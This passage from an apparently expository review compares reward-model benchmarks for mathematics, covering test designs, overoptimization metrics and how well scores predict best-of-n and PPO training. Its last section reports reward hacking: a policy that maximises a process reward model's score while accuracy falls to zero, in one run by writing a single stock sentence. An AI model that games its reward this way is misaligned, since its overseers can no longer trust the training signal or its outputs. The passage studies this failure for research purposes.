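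Malik and colleagues repeated the runs for the Llama-based models with a weaker KL penalty, and the gap remained. The gap also appeared on the original RewardBench, where the three models scored between 88.6% and 89.3%, higher than any of the matched models.

The cause is uncertain. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favor text from the language model they came from, so a Llama-based reward model may push the policy toward Llama's style even when that lowers quality. Best-of-16 sampling would limit this effect, since it can only choose among answers the policy already gives.

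This matters for RewardMATH because the benchmark ranks ready-made reward models, most of which come from different families than MetaMATH-Mistral-7B. A reward model with a high score could be good for selecting solutions but still poor for training a particular policy. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of using the finished reward model directly.

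## A controlled comparison of sixteen test designs

RewardMATH differs from RewardBench's mathematics pairs in three ways: it rewrites the correct solutions, takes incorrect solutions from many models, and includes nine incorrect solutions per problem instead of one. Six of the seven RewardMATH researchers measured the effect of each change separately in a follow-up study, presented at the July 2025 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Kim and colleagues built sixteen tests from MATH500, scored fourteen reward models on each, and checked which tests best predicted the results of optimizing two policies, MetaMATH-Mistral-7B and the general-purpose Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

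One of the sixteen tests uses RewardMATH's format and probably its data. However, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B scored 55.1% on this test and 51.3% in *AceMath*, perhaps because the two teams combined its step scores differently. The study is therefore directly relevant to RewardMATH, but it isn't an independent replication.

### Measuring the lost gain

Kim and colleagues needed a single number for how badly a reward model does under best-of-n sampling. They had the policy write 1,024 solutions to each problem and plotted true reward against x, the square root of the KL divergence. They drew one curve, f, for solutions selected by the true reward itself and another, g, for solutions selected by the reward model under test. Both curves follow the formula from Gao and colleagues, which starts at zero, so they show the gain over the unoptimized policy. The "degree of overoptimization", γ, is the area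 between the curves divided by the area under f:

γ = ∫ |f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫ f(x) dx,

where both integrals run from zero to the greatest distance measured.

A γ of 0 means the reward model selects as well as the true reward does. In the oracle version, which checks final answers, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B had a γ of 0.416 with the Mistral-based policy, so it lost about 42% of the possible gain. Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b, the small OpenAssistant model, had a γ of 0.994 and lost nearly all of the gain. With Llama 3, its γ was 1.018, so its selections were slightly worse on average than picking a solution at random.

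Despite its name, γ doesn't distinguish reward models that overoptimize from those that are merely weak. Suppose one reward model delivers half the possible gain at every distance. Another matches perfect selection at first, then declines until it has lost the whole gain at the end. Both can have a γ of 0.5, but only the second makes the policy worse as optimization continues.

In practice, γ is nearly a measure of best-of-n accuracy. Across the 14 reward models, a straight line fitted to the published oracle values accounts for 99% of the variation in best-of-64 accuracy on MATH500 with the Mistral-based policy. A test that correlates strongly with γ therefore predicts well how many problems best-of-n sampling will get right. These correlations don't show whether it can also predict the point at which performance starts to fall.

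### Matching, variety and number

The table shows how well accuracy on seven of the sixteen tests predicts the oracle version of γ, measured by r².

| Correct solution | Incorrect solutions | Mistral-based policy | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 from GPT-4 without preference training (RewardBench) | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| Rewritten | 1 from the same GPT-4 | 0.179 | 0.117 |
| Human | 1 from varied models | 0.252 | 0.216 |
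| Rewritten | 1 from varied models | 0.820 | 0.601 |
| Rewritten | 3 from varied models | 0.915 | 0.740 |
| Rewritten | 9 from varied models (RewardMATH) | 0.936 | 0.804 |
| Rewritten | 3 restyled versions of a GPT-4o solution | 0.214 | 0.068 |

With the Mistral-based policy, rewriting the correct solutions adds 0.15 to RewardBench's r², and varying the source of the incorrect ones adds 0.22. If these effects were additive, making both changes would bring r² to about 0.40, but it reaches 0.82. Either change alone leaves a difference in style that a reward model can use. Varying only the incorrect solutions leaves human-written correct ones that look unlike machine-written text, and Kim and colleagues found that rewriting only the correct solutions left a substantial length gap between them and GPT-4's incorrect ones.

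Most of this increase doesn't require a mixture of models. When Kim and colleagues paired the rewritten solutions with incorrect ones from a single model, r² was 0.497 for Gemma-2-27B, 0.683 for Qwen1.5-7B, 0.703 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.752 for Mixtral-8x7B. All four are far above the 0.179 for GPT-4's solutions and below the 0.820 for the mixture. Using many models mainly reduces the risk of choosing a single model that gives a low r².

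The number of incorrect solutions matters less. Increasing it from one to nine adds 0.12 with the Mistral-based policy and 0.20 with Llama 3, mostly from the first two extra solutions. This agrees with Wen and colleagues, who got only small improvements from using five answers per prompt instead of two. One well-matched pair per problem gives 87% of the total improvement over RewardBench with the Mistral-based policy and 74% with Llama 3.

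These results don't depend much on which incorrect solutions the random draw selected. A second draw changed r² by less than 0.01 in the tests with one and three incorrect solutions. RewardMATH's correlation also remains high without the two best reward models, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Removing them lowers the r² for its format from 0.94 to 0.88 with the Mistral-based policy.

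The restyled solutions come from a design based on RM-Bench, another 2024 benchmark for reward models. GPT-4o wrote an incorrect solution in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. For the perfect-cube problem, all three versions make the same mistake and arrive at 450. A reward model that misses the mistake in one version will probably miss it in the others. Kim and colleagues measured how far texts differ in meaning and found that incorrect solutions from varied models were almost five times as diverse as the restyled ones.

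Low diversity can't be the whole explanation. One incorrect solution from Gemma is no more diverse than three versions of a single GPT-4o solution, yet it gives an r² of 0.497, compared with 0.214. The styles also differ in length, so Kim and colleagues ran a related test that compared correct and incorrect solutions only within the same style. This lowered r² from 0.408 to 0.340, so differences in length between the styles don't seem to cause the low r². Something about GPT-4o's incorrect solutions may make them a poor test, much as GPT-4's are in RewardBench.

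### Individual reward models across the tests

The scores of individual reward models show why fixing one side of the comparison isn't enough. The first four columns of numbers are test scores in percent. The last two are the Mistral-based policy's accuracy on MATH500 after best-of-64 sampling and after PPO.

| Reward model | RewardBench format | Correct solution rewritten | Also 1 varied incorrect solution | RewardMATH format | Best-of-64 | PPO |
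|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b | 95.1 | 20.2 | 50.6 | 7.0 | 26.2 | 26.0 |
| GRM-Gemma-2B | 66.9 | 98.4 | 42.8 | 5.0 | 29.6 | not run |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.7 | 87.8 | 67.5 | 20.5 | 37.8 | 27.2 |
| Internlm2-7b-reward | 94.9 | 79.3 | 75.1 | 37.3 | 46.0 | 29.4 |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B | 79.9 | 80.0 | 86.1 | 55.1 | 56.2 | 29.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 66.4 | 65.2 | 88.9 | 59.4 | 52.8 | 30.2 |
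| *Random scoring* | *50.0* | *50.0* | *50.0* | *10.0* | | |

The small OpenAssistant model's accuracy fell from 95.1% to 20.2% when rewrites replaced the human solutions and the problems and incorrect solutions stayed the same. Losing a useful clue would have lowered accuracy only to about 50%, but the model scored the incorrect solution higher in about four out of five pairs. A preference for short text could explain this if the rewrites were usually longer than GPT-4's incorrect solutions. When the incorrect solutions came from varied models and were similar in length to the rewrites, accuracy was 50.6%, about the same as guessing.

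Rewriting the correct solutions had the opposite effect on GRM-Gemma-2B, a small classifier. It raised the model's score from 66.9% to 98.4%, because it replaced a style the model gave low rewards with one it gave high rewards. But with one varied incorrect solution the model scored below chance, and in RewardMATH's format it ranked the correct solution first for only 5.0% of the problems.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model, ranked eleventh of the 14 models in RewardBench's format and first in RewardMATH's. Its score fell only from 66.4% to 59.4%, although it had to choose among ten solutions instead of two. Rewriting the human solutions made almost no difference, so their brevity wasn't its main problem. Replacing GPT-4's incorrect solutions with varied ones raised its score to 88.9%. Perhaps GPT-4's mistakes are unusually hard for this model to detect. In best-of-64 sampling,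 the policy scored 52.8% when this model selected its answers, twice the 26.2% it scored with the OpenAssistant model, which had ranked higher in RewardBench's format.

### Predicting best-of-n sampling and PPO

Kim and colleagues also built tests with three correct and three incorrect solutions per problem, all from varied models. They scored these tests by accuracy, which requires every correct solution to outscore every incorrect one, and by a metric they call "matrix". This is the share of the nine pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution in which the correct one scores higher.

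The next table compares five tests on the Mistral-based policy. The r² values for γ come from the study. Those for best-of-64 sampling on the translated Chinese exam problems and for PPO come from linear fits to the study's published scores.

| Test | γ | Best-of-64, Chinese exam | PPO, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench format | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Rewritten correct solution, 1 varied incorrect | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
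| RewardMATH format | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 3 correct, 3 incorrect, accuracy | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| 3 correct, 3 incorrect, share of pairs | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

The results in the exam column support RewardMATH's design. Shared problems can't explain the r² of 0.83, and using nine incorrect solutions predicts clearly better than using one. For PPO, however, RewardMATH's format predicts slightly worse than a single matched pair, and the best predictor is the share of pairs in the three-against-three test.

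Kim and colleagues noticed the same reversal across the sixteen tests. Tests that correlated more strongly with γ generally correlated more strongly with PPO results too, but at the highest correlations with γ, the PPO correlation dropped from over 0.83 to about 0.74. They relate this to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops working well once people make it a target, and advise designers to monitor γ without trying to maximize a benchmark's correlation with it.

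Kim and colleagues also give a more specific explanation. They measured γ with best-of-n sampling, where only the top-scoring solution counts. But PPO learns from the scores of all the solutions it generates, so a reward model that usually scores correct ones higher can still teach the policy something useful. Unlike strict accuracy, the share of pairs gives such a model credit.

Either way, the evidence for a reversal is weak. Only ten reward models went through PPO with the Mistral-based policy, because the runs required a lot of compute. If ten independent reward models gave an r² of 0.74, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.26 to 0.93, which includes 0.83. The policies' accuracies also ranged only from 26.0% to 30.2%, a difference of 21 problems out of 500, and each score has a standard error of about two points. In best-of-64 sampling, by contrast, accuracies with the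 same ten reward models ranged from 26.2% to 56.2%.

Large differences between good reward models also disappeared under PPO. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B beat Internlm2-7b-reward by ten points in best-of-64 sampling, but the policies trained with them using PPO both reached 29.4%. As with RewardBench 2, the weakest reward models account for part of the correlation between RewardMATH's format and the PPO results. Without the OpenAssistant model and Beaver-7b-v2.0, r² falls from 0.67 to 0.54.

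The results for Llama 3 are similar but come from only nine reward models, all classifiers. Kim and colleagues left out process reward models because they couldn't reliably get this policy to divide its solutions into steps. The share of pairs again predicted PPO results best, with an r² of about 0.82, compared with 0.68 for RewardMATH's format and 0.62 for the single matched pair.

The study also lists a "matrix" score for the one-against-nine test, but the published values look like mean reciprocal ranks. The OpenAssistant model gets 27.0, close to the mean reciprocal rank of about 29% that random scoring gives. If the score were the share of pairs ranked correctly, it should be close to 50%, because the model won 50.6% of its comparisons with single incorrect solutions from a similar mix of models. The three-against-three tests are therefore better for comparing accuracy with the share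 of pairs.

### Code and safety

To see whether the approach works outside mathematics, Kim and colleagues built tests for code and safety. Each prompt has three correct and three incorrect answers, and a classifier's score is the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which it rates the correct answer higher. In the safety test, a correct answer refuses a harmful request or helps with a harmless one. The researchers compared the scores of nine classifiers with the results of best-of-16 sampling from Llama 3, using different prompts for the test and the sampling.

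For code, where running a program shows whether it works, the new test predicted the results better than RewardBench and RM-Bench. For safety, the new test's r² was not statistically significant. Its rank correlation was above 0.6, better than for the other two benchmarks, but with nine reward models it would have to reach about 0.7 to be significant at the 5% level. RM-Bench had a strong negative correlation, so choosing a reward model by its RM-Bench safety score would have tended to make the policy less safe.

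Kim and colleagues attribute the unstable safety results to GPT-4o-mini, which they used to judge whether the policy had refused. The small sample of 200 safety prompts probably contributed too. Neither extension included PPO or used RewardMATH's one-against-nine format, so the extensions support the general advice about varied sources and multiple comparisons more than they support the benchmark itself.

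### High reward without correct answers

*Reward Under Attack*, a March 2026 study of process reward models, also tested the two models that score highest in RewardMATH's format, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B. Rephrasing a solution without changing the mathematics lowered its score by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, so neither model relies heavily on wording, which fits their high scores. But adding a false assumption to the reasoning lowered the Skywork model's score by only 0.15 on average, compared with 0.78 for the Qwen model.

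The researchers then trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to maximize its scores from a process reward model. They used group relative policy optimization, which is related to PPO and compares several answers to the same problem. The problems came from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult competition for high-school students.

The paper's headline result, near-perfect reward with less than 4% of answers correct, combines two training runs. One run used Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B as the reward model, a smaller relative of the 7-billion-parameter model that Kim and colleagues tested. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. The other run used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which ranked first in RewardMATH's format. The reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero.

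The low accuracy partly reflects the choice of policy and problems. A year's AIME has 30 problems, so 3% to 4% is about one correct answer, and a policy this small would struggle with them under any reward model. The large rise in reward without any improvement in accuracy is more telling. To estimate how much of the rise came from style for the Skywork model, the researchers rephrased the trained policy's solutions to 2025 AIME problems. The average reward dropped from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy averaged 0.246, so about 43% of the gain depended on wording.

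With the Qwen model, the policy stopped solving problems. It learned to write only a single sentence saying that it would work step by step. The reward model had been trained to find errors, and this sentence contained no mathematical error, so it received the maximum score.

The same reward model had produced the best PPO result, 30.2%, in the study by Kim and colleagues. The two experiments used different policies, problems and training methods, so we can't tell which difference prevented the collapse in the earlier one. RewardMATH couldn't have predicted the collapse, because every answer it compares is an attempt to solve the problem.
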